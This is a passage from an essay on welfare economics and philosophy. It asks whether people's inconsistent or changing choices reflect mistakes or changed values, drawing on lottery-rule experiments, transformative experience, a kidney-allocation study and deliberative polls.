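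Economists face the same choice about what to count as error. An essay from LSE argues that they need specific grounds, such as a false belief, before they treat any of a person's inconsistent choices as mistaken. In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) ask economists to be explicit about the values behind such judgments. They distinguish the features of an option that influence a person from those that ought to matter to her, and stress that the theorist decides which features ought to matter. In their example, a politician's team sways a voter by secretly inflating his visibility on social media. The theorist thinks the voter should care about the manipulation, but the voter might consider it an acceptable way to campaign.

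Their own proposal, which they call consumer autonomy, leaves more of the decision to the person. If someone is unaware of an irrelevant influence on her choice, an economist should not automatically treat that choice as a guide to her welfare. Awareness is not enough, since an addict may know exactly what is influencing him and be unable to resist it. But the economist's main task becomes telling people what affects their choices, instead of calculating what they would have chosen without those influences.

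The economist still has to decide what to tell people. If he tells the diner that she orders more chicken when it comes first on the menu, she can say whether she minds. If he also points out that she has never tried to picture a chicken's life in the shed, he may prompt reflection that changes her values.

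## Whether people disown their inconsistencies when shown them

Asking the diner whether she minds also tests the modeller's list of errors. If a choice is a mistake by her own standards, she should want to correct it once someone points it out, as Savage did with Allais's puzzle. Since the 1960s, experimenters have tested whether other people do the same. They mostly use lotteries, because the standard theory of rational choice under risk has exact rules for when choices between lotteries are consistent.

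### Four rules and an example

Most of the experiments test some of these rules:

- **Transitivity:** someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C.
- **Irrelevant alternatives:** someone who chooses A from A, B and C should still choose A when only A and B are left.
- **Dominance:** if one lottery gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amount, a person should choose that lottery.
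- **Independence:** someone who chooses A over B should also choose a 50% chance of A over a 50% chance of B, if the other 50% brings the same result either way. The same holds for any other percentage.

The common answers to Allais's puzzle break independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, give an example that breaks the rule about irrelevant alternatives. A person chooses among three lotteries: black gives a 20% chance of $10, grey a 40% chance of $6 and white a 20% chance of $7. She picks black. When she later chooses between only black and grey, she picks grey. Removing white, which she hadn't chosen, changed her choice between the other two. Perhaps black looked better beside white, which offers the same chance of a smaller prize.

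If an experimenter shows her the two choices together, she can switch the first to grey or the second to black. She can also decide that she doesn't care about the rule.

### Early experiments

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives problems that tempted them to break five such rules. They read arguments for and against the rules, discussed them with him for about half an hour and could then change their choices. Most of their choices followed the rules either from the start or after the discussion. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) review this work and mention a common worry that MacCrimmon may have unintentionally steered the executives.

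The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead. In a 1974 experiment, 29 people made hypothetical choices of Allais's kind, read an argument for choosing differently and then chose again. Few revised their choices, and violations of independence persisted. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before they chose. They rated the argument against independence more convincing, but most then followed independence in Allais's problem. It is hard to say whether their ratings or their choices expressed what they really thought.

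### Reconsidering retirement investments

Benjamin and colleagues tried to break the rules into parts simple enough to need no argument. They asked 596 Cornell students to choose between hypothetical investments that would determine how much they could spend each year in retirement. Students received $40.25 per session whatever they chose, and 237 came back for a second session two to four weeks later.

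The students faced the same investments in seven formats. One format might show a 50% chance of entering a second lottery with a 50% chance of some income, while another would show a 25% chance of that income. If a student chose differently in two formats that are equivalent under the standard theory, the program showed her both choices and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify choosing differently. She could then change either choice, both or neither. If her choices broke transitivity, she could rank the options or decline to rank them.

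Among the students who attended both sessions, inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and violations of transitivity fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. The program also asked students to reconsider some pairs of choices that already matched. They changed these only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% for pairs that conflicted, so they were not changing their answers just because they were asked to reconsider them.

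One kind of inconsistency did not decline. The rule was that a person should make the same later investment choices whether or not she first had to turn down a safe investment. Students broke it 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end. Some of them may really care about what they have given up, but their choices did not shift in the direction predicted by Benjamin and colleagues' model of that concern.

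Benjamin and colleagues regard the revised choices as closer to what people would prefer with full deliberation and no cognitive error. But their statistical analysis fits at least as well with the view that correcting error reveals only what people want now. They estimated that the variance of the random error in students' choices fell by about 70%, while the students' average risk aversion showed no clear change. On these figures, the sessions mostly removed noise from preferences that stayed the same. However, the estimates assume that the underlying preferences obey the standard theory, which is part of what is in dispute.

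The students' reasons were more mixed. When they revised a choice, they said 45.7% of the time that they had made a mistake, and 38.4% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the rule, because they take the second to mean that students came to understand their preferences better. But what the students wanted may actually have changed, in which case the procedure was creating new preferences as well as correcting how students expressed their old ones.

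### Letting a rule choose

A student may change an answer because she thinks the experimenter wants her to. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to avoid this by first asking people which rules they wanted to follow, so that any later conflict would be between two of their own decisions. They tested 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants earned about $14 for an hour, including $7 for turning up, and the rest depended on one of their decisions, drawn at random.

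The experiment had three stages:

1. Participants saw each rule as a diagram with coloured circles standing for lotteries. They decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or to make it themselves. Mixed in with the standard rules were control rules that required the opposite. Under the control version of transitivity, for example, someone who chose A over B and B over C would get C instead of A.
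2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because people often break the rules on them.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and the lotteries they had chosen. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or do nothing.

On average, about 85% of participants adopted each standard rule, and about 10% adopted each control rule. Adopting a rule did not help people follow it. People who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not adopted it, a difference that could easily be chance.

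The table shows what people did about choices that violated rules they had adopted. It includes two further rules. Consistency requires the same choice whenever the same two lotteries appear. Under branch independence, if two lotteries share a possible result with the same probability, replacing that result with the same new one in both lotteries should not change the choice.

| Rule | Violations | Changed lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
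|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All control rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, people either dropped the rule and changed their choices too, or changed their choices but still broke the rule. When people resolved a conflict between their lottery choices and a standard rule, they usually kept the rule and changed the choices. With control rules, they more often dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, but they warn against generalizing this to all violations.

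A follow-up with 500 people online gives a reason for that caution. It tested only independence and its opposite, which served as the control. Participants received $7, and one in ten also received a bonus that depended on a decision. Of the participants, 75% adopted independence and 25% adopted its opposite. But those who broke a rule they had adopted revised their lottery choices to fit it 31% of the time, whichever rule it was. So people who revise their choices to fit independence may just be deferring to whatever rule they have already accepted.

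People with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses problems with tempting wrong answers, changed their lottery choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped independence. People with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. If violations of independence were simply reasoning errors, we would expect better reasoners to be more inclined to correct them.

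### Violations that people keep

Humphrey and Kruse used Slovic and Tversky's method with larger samples and real stakes. They gave people arguments against their choices and let them choose again. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that violations of independence again persisted after people read Savage's arguments.

Bayle and colleagues also reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory data. The original analysis treated every violation as a separate piece of evidence, although one person could contribute many and some rules had more lotteries than others (dominance alone accounts for 194 of the 468 violations). When Bayle and colleagues allowed for both problems and looked at each rule separately, people were clearly more willing to correct violations of the standard rule than of its control version in only two cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

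There was no clear difference for the other four rules, but this doesn't show that people reject those rules. Participants corrected 79% of their violations of consistency, a higher share than for any other rule. But hardly anyone had adopted the control version of consistency, so there were only seven violations of it for comparison.

Bayle and colleagues then recruited 451 people online in the United States and tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. Each participant received £1.50 plus an average of £2.14 from their decisions. People who had adopted and broken the standard rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the control rule. The difference was in the same direction as in the laboratory, but the laboratory figures on the same measure were about 71% and 17%. In the online study, 51% of participants adopted the control rule, compared with 12%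 in the laboratory, so many of the online participants were probably not reading closely.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues challenge the original conclusion more directly in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026). They suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the rules look too attractive and had given people no reason to break them, such as regret. The table shows a choice from their experiment. A random draw decides which column applies.

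| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30. The first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so under the dominance rule everyone should choose the first. But someone who chooses the first might end up in the last column, with nothing, knowing that the second would have paid €30. She might choose the second to avoid that. In an earlier experiment with prizes of £10 and £3, 42% of 90 people chose the second lottery.

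Herweg and colleagues studied 237 people at the University of Bonn, most of them undergraduates. Sessions took about 90 minutes and paid about €26 on average, and the pay again depended partly on one randomly drawn decision. Participants saw four standard rules, described as "choice assistants", and no control rules. For each rule, they then reviewed all their choices at once, whether or not they had adopted or broken the rule.

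Herweg and colleagues classified each person's record on each rule. They called a violation a mistake if the person later corrected her choices and ended up endorsing the rule, and intentional if she still broke the rule at the end and did not endorse it. Of the 948 records, 59% contained no violation, 16% were hard to interpret, and 25% were clear violations. About 70% of the clear violations were intentional, but these made up only about 18% of all records.

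### Why the experiments disagree

Whom a study counts makes the largest measurable difference to its results. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered a revision only to people who had adopted a rule and then broken it, so their figures exclude anyone who, for example, rejected transitivity and then violated it. When Herweg and colleagues left such people out of their data, the share of clear violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule.

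| Rule | Intentional share, everyone | Intentional share, initial adopters only |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Counting everyone has its own bias, because people who change nothing out of inertia can be counted as having violated a rule intentionally. Suppose a participant doesn't adopt transitivity because she prefers to make her own choices, then breaks it by accident and changes nothing at the review. Herweg and colleagues would call her violation intentional, although changing anything would have required clicking a button that opened another screen. In about 71% of the violations they classed as intentional, the person had not changed her mind about the rule between the first stage and the last. Many of these people may have held firm views, but some may only have wanted to finish.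 Nielsen and Rehbeck found signs of such fatigue when they charged people $1 to decline a rule, which led to more conflicts to review. Participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

The absence of control rules may also have lowered adoption, since a sensible rule could look better beside an absurd one. Without that contrast, an average of only 61% of the Bonn participants adopted each standard rule, ranging from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence. But Herweg and colleagues also used different participants and described the rules more exactly, so the missing control rules may not explain the lower adoption. Control rules also made it possible to see that online participants fitted their lotteries to independence and to its opposite equally often.

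How the lotteries were displayed mattered less than Herweg and colleagues had expected. They showed another 112 people the same lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's simpler format, which doesn't show how the results of the two lotteries line up. Nobody violated dominance in this format, because it was easy to see which lottery was better. For each of the other three rules, 71% to 87% of clear violations were still intentional. People evidently stood by violations even without seeing the possible regret laid out in columns.

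The remaining possible explanation is complexity. Bayle and colleagues point out that transitivity and irrelevant alternatives involve simple lotteries, while dominance, independence and branch independence require people to think about lotteries within lotteries. People may fail to correct violations of these more complex rules because they can't follow why the rules apply. This would explain why people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment adopted dominance more widely than any other rule, yet corrected their violations of it least. Some people also keep violating simple rules, which complexity would not explain.

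Bayle and colleagues also suggest that people who keep violating independence are rejecting it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they don't understand it, since people have to understand a rule before they can reject it. The experiments with written arguments come closest to ensuring that people understand independence, because the arguments explain the rule in terms of the actual choice, and violations persist in those experiments. So there is a serious possibility that people are rejecting this rule. That matters for the doctor with the unconscious patient, because her corrected model assumes that the patient's real preferences obey independence.

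### Which choice was the mistake

If a person understands the objection to her choices and still stands by them, that is good evidence that they are not errors by her own standards. The diner breaks the consistency rule whenever she orders chicken one evening and lentils the next from the same menu. The modeller treated her 27 lentil dinners as noise. If he showed her the record, she might agree that she had been careless, or she might say that she likes a change now and then. In the second case, a system that ordered chicken every night would take away variety she wanted.

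A revision is harder to interpret. Someone who chose black from three lotteries and grey from two can satisfy the rule about irrelevant alternatives by choosing black both times or grey both times. The rule does not favour either. Transitivity leaves even more room. If a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, she can restore consistency by reversing any one of the three choices:

| Choice she reverses | Resulting order, best first |
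|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |
| C over A | A, B, C |

Each option comes first in one of the orders and last in another, so an economist who corrected her choices without consulting her could pick any of the three as her favourite.

The experimenters let people choose the direction themselves, which is better evidence than an economist's guess. But people may decide on a direction only when they have to. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and reported switching them all to what the rule would pick. This person seems to have used the rule to settle questions they had no firm view on. That is a sensible use for a rule, but the resulting preference may not have existed beforehand.

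If people were recovering preferences they already had, they should arrive at the same ones each time. Benjamin and colleagues checked this with the students who came back for a second session. A student's choices in the two sessions agreed 68.1% of the time before revision and 72.2% after. Most students faced different sums of money in the second session, but among those who faced the same sums, agreement rose only from 72.5% to 77.7%. Benjamin and colleagues reasonably take the increase as a sign that students were moving towards the same preferences in both sessions. But the increase is small compared with the fall of almost two thirds in inconsistencies between formats. Students became much more consistent within each session than they did from one session to the next, and some of their inconsistencies had returned by the start of the second session.

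None of these revisions involved much reflection on values. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study, people who changed their lottery choices to fit the independence rule first clicked after about 28 seconds, and people who dropped the rule first clicked after about 41. The gambles were small, and the experimenters gave people no new facts and no reason to ask whether money was worth caring about. Benjamin and colleagues' students spent longer and considered larger sums, but they too were only checking whether their choices were consistent.

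A person can also change her values without having been inconsistent. Suppose the diner always ordered chicken before she thought about the shed and always ordered lentils afterwards. Her choices would be consistent within each period, so an experimenter looking for conflicts would have found none to show her.

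## When reflection changes values instead of fixing mistakes

If the diner now always orders lentils, she may say that her old chicken dinners were wrong. She could mean that she failed to order what she wanted, or that she wanted the wrong thing. One way to tell is to compare her choices with the standards she held at the time, meaning what she counted for or against a dish and how heavily. A choice was a mistake if it failed those standards given the actual facts. If it met them but she now rejects those standards, her values changed.

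The test gives the expected result in most of the clear cases. Ron's request for medicine B was a mistake, because he wanted to recover and B was the worse treatment. The addict who gives in to an urge acts against his own considered wish to stop. But for the man who dislikes dogs, the test's result differs from Brandt's. Avoiding dogs met the man's own standards, so it was not a mistake, even if his dislike later fades.

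This test requires evidence of people's standards that is separate from their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck had such evidence because their participants adopted rules before choosing between lotteries. By this test, participants who later changed their choices to fit a rule were correcting mistakes. Those who dropped the rule had either changed their standards or realized they had never really held that one.

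### The diner's old standards

In the formula from earlier, chicken's lead over lentils is 1 − w × h, where h is how badly the diner thinks the birds lived and w is how much that matters to her.

| | w | h | Chicken's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she ordered chicken | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Same standards, true facts | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| After reflection | 1.8 | 1 | −0.8 |

Under her old values and the true facts, chicken still led by 0.4 points, so the chicken dinners were not mistakes. The lead eventually fell by 1.8 points, 0.6 from correcting her belief and 1.2 from the change in her values.

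If the 27 lentil dinners were slips, though, they were mistakes, because she favoured chicken when she ordered them. Being glad of them now wouldn't mean she chose well by the standards she had then.

### Becoming a parent

Some changes are too large for anyone to work out beforehand. L. A. Paul's *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019) discusses experiences that change a person in two connected ways, by teaching her what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and by changing her core preferences or her sense of who she is. Becoming a parent can do both, while tasting durian, a pungent fruit that the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* uses as an example, usually does only the first.

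A woman might spend her thirties working late, travelling and avoiding her friends' noisy children, then have a child and be willing to give up any of this for the child's sake. Her earlier choices met the standards she had at the time, so they were not mistakes. An error model fitted to those choices could remove the evenings when she stayed at work out of habit and so measure more accurately how much she valued her career and her freedom. It could not estimate her love for her child, because none of those choices express it, and her choices about other people's children would be a poor substitute.

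A modeller could instead ask people who already have children. Paul doubts that this is enough, because parents can describe what parenthood was like for them but not what it would be like for her. According to the encyclopedia, other philosophers think such testimony can be enough for a rational decision. Even if they are right, the modeller would still be predicting her values from other people's lives, as with the thousand diners.

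Paul also points out that some parents get roughly what they expected, some find that the mix of joy and difficulty doesn't suit them, and others are surprised by what parenthood is like but are changed by it so that they welcome it. A woman who has always liked playful company may find that her child provides more of it than she expected, which corrects a belief. But if she finds the broken nights as bad as she feared and no longer thinks they matter much, her values have changed.

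Having a child is not a form of reflection, and a month of thinking about it would not have the same effect. But several accounts of idealized preferences, including those that Sobel traces, ask what a person would want if she knew what living through each option would be like. If she can learn this only from an experience that also changes what she cares about, then imagining her fully informed may require imagining her with different values.

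### Learning to love music

The philosopher Agnes Callard disputes the idea that people become parents in a single leap. According to Thomason's review of her book *Aspiration*, she points out that they imagine parenthood, try to learn about it and watch children while thinking about having their own. If she is right, there may be no clear date when new values replace the old ones. A modeller could not simply split the record of a person's choices in two, because many of the choices in between would express values the person was still acquiring.

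In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) distinguishes two ways people deliberately change themselves. In *self-cultivation*, a person changes to serve values she already has. Callard used to be a vegetarian, but on visits to her extended family in Hungary she came to think refusing their food made her a bad guest. Because she already valued hospitality, she gave up vegetarianism and even tried to enjoy the meat. By the test, her earlier refusals were mistakes, at least if she is right about what hospitality required. An observer who saw only her meals might conclude she had stopped caring about animals, when she was acting on the value she had always placed on hospitality.

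In *aspiration*, a person tries to acquire a value she does not yet have. Callard's example is Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music. He takes a music appreciation class, listens to one piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He doesn't expect this to relax him or impress anyone, and it takes time and money from things he already cares about. Callard thinks it would sound hollow if he said he was doing it because music is valuable in itself, since he can't yet appreciate that value. Staying at home met his standards before he began, so if he later thinks he was missing something important, his standards have changed.

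Bill's earlier choices would imply a low score for classical music, and filtering out errors would only make that estimate more precise. His choices while he is learning are no easier to interpret. Suppose he starts a symphony on a streaming service every night and gives up after ten minutes. The service could treat the starts as errors and stop offering him symphonies. That might fairly reflect what he enjoys now, but it would remove the choices by which he is trying to learn to enjoy classical music. It would also be a mild case of the reward lock-in that Carroll and colleagues warn about.

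Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, argues more generally that learning to value something new can't be analysed as satisfying values one already has. This contradicts the view, held by some philosophers, that a person's reasons for acting are whatever she could reach by reasoning well from her current desires. Callard therefore introduces *proleptic reasons*, which a person acts on while knowing that she does not yet fully appreciate the value she is pursuing.

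In his *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, Katsafanas (2019) argues that ordinary desires can explain such cases without a special kind of reason. He used to hate running and spent every run wanting to stop. But he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge, so he kept running and eventually came to love it for its own sake. Another review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, criticizes Callard for describing people who respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them.

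These are good objections to Callard's theory of reasons, but they don't help a modeller much. Katsafanas doesn't doubt that people sometimes set out to acquire new values. His early desires explain why he started running, but someone else with the same desires might have kept hating it and taken up gardening. A modeller who studied his first runs could have learned that he liked being outdoors and wanted to stop running, but not that he would come to love running itself.

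### Whether the later value was there all along

The diner may disagree with the test's result. She may say she always cared about suffering and has only now seen what this implied, so ordering chicken was a mistake by her own standards. If people can redescribe every change this way, reflection only corrects errors and never changes values. Callard expects this reply and admits that a determined opponent can reinterpret almost any example, since even Bill must have seen some value in music before he signed up for the class.

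The diner is right only if she already had a standard that would have favoured lentils once she knew the facts. She may have used to say that no meal was worth an animal's misery but never applied this to chicken, in which case her w was high from the start. Or, as a defender of the first view would say, she may have underestimated how bad the shed was. Either would make her old orders mistakes, and she could support this claim with evidence from before she reflected, such as what she said about other animals or what else she refused to buy.

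A very general standard is not enough to show that someone already held a more specific value. When Callard was about to start a doctorate in Classics, she would have said only that she wanted something like "a fulfilling life". Almost any career she came to love could have met that description, so that wish does not show that she already valued Greek and Latin texts. Similarly, the diner may always have wanted to eat decently, but she could have decided that this meant eating lentils, choosing free-range chicken or just having good table manners.

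Her own sense of having discovered what she valued is weak evidence that she valued it before. If she had instead spent the month with the poultry farmer and concluded that she had been sentimental about birds, she might have said, just as sincerely, that she had found out what she cared about all along. If she could have reached either conclusion, it is hard to believe that both were her settled view beforehand. People also sometimes defend chatbot replies they never chose, so their memory of the standards they held last year is probably imperfect too.

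The formula may explain why a change of values can feel like a discovery. When the diner looks back and asks what she would have ordered if she had known about the shed, she assumes she already had her present values, with w at 1.8. She gets 1 − 1.8 × 1 = −0.8 and concludes that she ordered chicken only because she didn't know. But her w was 0.6 at the time, so even if she had known, she would still have favoured chicken by 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4.

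She could also say she discovered that the birds' suffering always mattered morally, whether or not she cared about it. This assumes that there are moral facts independent of her attitudes and that a month of reading and talking brought her closer to them. Even then, her old orders were wrong by morality's standards but not by her own, so she could have learned a moral truth and changed her values at the same time. Many people, however, already want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Their past choices could therefore be mistakes by their own standards, but a modeller would have to decide what is right before correcting them.

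Calling it a change of values also assumes that she had definite standards to begin with. If she had never considered how much a bird's life should count, w may have had no particular value before the month began, and then the test gives no answer. On the third view this would be common, and she would have been constructing a standard as she reflected. Paul's account combines discovery with change, since a person first learns what an experience is like and that knowledge can then change her values. According to the encyclopedia, it is still an open question whether the knowledge has to come first or can arrive together with the change in values.

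### Kidney patients over several sessions

In these examples we can stipulate what the person valued at each stage, but researchers usually have only her answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Vijay Keswani and colleagues studied how people's moral judgments changed over periods of up to two weeks. Participants saw pairs of hypothetical patients and decided which one should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past drinking and past violent crimes.

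Each session had 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were about two days apart on average. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the feature order and patient positions shuffled so that people would not recognize the repeats. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, 132 of whom completed all five.

When people saw a pair again, they departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time on average. Their answers were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient and less stable when the features were more evenly divided. People who considered more features also changed their answers more, as did people who took longer to decide, though to a lesser extent. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is more than random noise. The link between instability and difficulty is weak support for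 this, because the standard choice model also predicts that noise will reverse more answers when two options score almost the same.

They also looked for changes in how people decided. For each person and session, they fitted a statistical model to the 60 answers, then checked how often the models from two sessions made the same predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. Agreement, adjusted for chance, declined as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was only −0.12. The models would differ a little even if the person had not changed, because 60 answers are not many for estimating the weights of eight features.

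Finally, they divided people at the median on each measure, which gave four groups. "Stable" here means more stable than the typical participant.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then simplified in the same way |
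| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features throughout, but changed how much each one counted |

The simplification in the first two groups is especially hard to interpret. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have become mentally tired and looked only at what mattered most to them. If so, developers of a kidney-allocation system might prefer the earlier answers, which people gave while considering all the information. But people often start with complicated ways of deciding and simplify them as they work out what they think. If that happened here, the later answers reflect their better-formed view.

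Suppose a participant begins by weighing life expectancy, dependants and drinking, and by the last session looks almost entirely at life expectancy. Her choices would be the same under any of three explanations. She may be tired, in which case her late answers are mistakes, because she still thinks dependants matter. She may have decided that dependants shouldn't count, which means her values have changed and her early answers were right by the standards she held then. Or she may always have thought that only medical benefit should count and been distracted at first by the other details, which would make her early answers the mistakes.

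Those who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. In the two groups that simplified, these ratings differed more from the fitted models than in the other groups, apparently because people still rated several features as relevant while using only a few. This slightly favours fatigue as the explanation, or at least suggests that they had not rejected the other features. But the difference was borderline, and it did not appear when the researchers compared people's rankings of the features or their written descriptions of their strategies. In the closing questions, the researchers did not ask people whether they had changed their minds, or why.

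The timing of the answers might help a little to distinguish tiredness from a settled view. Ordinary tiredness should build up during a session and wear off in the two days before the next one, whereas a settled view should carry over. But boredom with the whole study would carry over too.

The other two groups are also ambiguous. Their members may not have formed a view yet, or they may prefer to judge each case on its details because the stakes are so high. The group that was unstable on both measures answered faster than the group with unstable answers and stable models, possibly because its members thought less about each pair. Their choices were also the hardest to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate neural network on each person's choices, the error rate for one common type of network was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable one.

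Keswani and colleagues say they could not tell from the choices why any particular person changed. They call this "a fundamental limitation of choice-based preference learning" and recommend asking people for their reasons.

### A weekend of deliberation

Unlike the kidney study, deliberative polls give people new facts and arguments before asking them again. Researchers survey a sample of the public, bring people together to read briefing materials, question experts and talk in small groups, and then repeat the survey. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues analyse America in One Room, which brought together more than 500 registered voters from around the United States for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 people did not attend but answered the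 same questions before and after the event.

Before the weekend, Democrats and Republicans were sharply divided on 26 of 49 policy proposals. Afterwards the two sides were closer on 22 of the 26, and 19 of these shifts were statistically significant. In *America in One Room*, NORC, which conducted the surveys, reports that Democrats' positive feelings towards Republicans also rose by 13 points and Republicans' towards Democrats by 14.

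The control group makes it much less likely that events in the news, or answering the same survey twice, caused these changes. It can't show which part of the weekend caused them, because everyone who attended received the facts, heard the arguments and met people from the other side. For example, a man might oppose granting more work visas because he thinks they lower local wages. An expert might convince him that the effect is small, which would correct a belief. A fellow participant might describe what the rules have done to her family, and he might come to care more about people like her. Or he might have cared all along and learned from her what the rules do. His support for more visas could rise by the same amount in all three cases.

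In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again about a year later and found significant differences in how they intended to vote. That the effects lasted doesn't help much in telling whether deliberation changed people's values or corrected their mistakes, because people can remember facts for a year as well as keep new values. The researchers attribute the differences to greater engagement with politics.

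An earlier deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, helps to separate the effect of discussion from other effects of taking part, such as reading about the issues beforehand. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, had half the participants discuss airport expansion first and then revenue sharing between towns, while the other half discussed them in the opposite order. Halfway through, the researchers could compare people who had discussed an issue with people at the same event who had not discussed it yet. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, which summarizes the 133-participant experiment, classifies the treatment as "information". But people in a discussion also hear what others care about, so the comparison doesn't separate new facts from new values either.

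To do that, researchers would need to record people's standards before they deliberate. They could ask the man how much he cares about local wages and about migrant families, and what he thinks the visa policy would do to each. After the weekend they could ask again, and calculate which position his old priorities would favour given his new beliefs. If that matched his new position, correcting his beliefs would be enough to explain the change. If it did not, his values might have changed, although he might also have answered carelessly or gone along with the group. Another group that received only the briefing materials would help show how much of the shift came from the facts alone.

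## Whether preferences reached on reflection have more authority

Suppose researchers did all this and found that the man supports more visas because he now cares more about migrant families. They would still have to decide whether anyone acting for him should follow his new values or his old ones. If the only standard is what he himself cares about, it is hard to explain why the new values should take priority because he has thought about them, though many people would choose them for that reason.

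### Why repair a watch?

Subjectivists about well-being hold that a person's attitudes determine what is good for her. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks why they should then consult improved versions of her attitudes and not the ones she has. He contrasts this with improving a watch. Someone who wants to know the time can make her watch more reliable by charging its battery or cleaning its mechanism, and these repairs make sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and there would be nothing to repair.

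Enoch suspects that subjectivists appeal to informed desires because actual desires give the wrong answers. Ron, for example, wants medicine B, which is plainly worse for him. Informed desires give better answers, but Enoch thinks that adjusting a theory until it produces the expected results is ad hoc. He is also not persuaded by the fact that people often imagine an option more fully before deciding whether it would be good for them. He thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He concedes that his argument does not count against subjectivists who openly set out to revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel points out that many prominent subjectivists do this.

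If there are independent facts about value, preferences reached on reflection can have more authority because reflection can detect those facts. But they would have it only to the extent that reflection did detect them, and someone could think sincerely for a month and still end up further from the truth.

Sobel offers subjectivists a different answer, using the example of a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers clear her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. They are trying to get right what each flavour tastes like to her, and they don't need to know her favourite beforehand or believe that one flavour is objectively best. Sobel thinks informed desires matter for the same reason. If a person misunderstands an option, her desire is in a sense for "the option as it is falsely imagined to be". The diner, for example,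 wanted a chicken that had lived outdoors, and the restaurant didn't have one.

He also doubts that philosophers chose full information to get the answers they wanted, because it is hard to know what a fully informed person would want. He rejects Enoch's claim that only actual desires can connect a person to her good without alienating her from it. Someone who would love butter pecan ice cream need not find it foreign just because she has never tried it. People ask locals which restaurants are good without worrying that the answer will give them someone else's desires.

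Enoch did not accept this defence. His response, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, returns to the observation that philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely count all of those responses. Still, Sobel gives a good reason to favour the diner's informed preference over one based on a false belief about the shed.

Sobel's reason supports only some of the changes that reflection brings. On his account, accurate understanding can create a new desire as well as sustain an old one. If the diner comes to care three times as much about the birds, she will order lentils whatever caused the change. But her new preference has the better claim if she changed because she finally grasped what life in the shed was like. Sobel's argument gives it no extra authority if she changed because her friend is charming and she wanted to agree with him.

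### Whether the challenge reaches error correction

De-noising seems to avoid Enoch's challenge. A modeller who filters out slips treats a person's choices as evidence of her preference, much as a watch is evidence of the time. Her preference doesn't depend on her slips, so correcting for them makes sense for the same reason that repairing a watch does.

This defence requires a preference that exists independently of the choices. The diner has one by stipulation, but Joe, who takes the cake or the fruit depending on which is in front, may not. If he doesn't, a modeller who averages his choices across the two displays isn't recovering a preference he already had.

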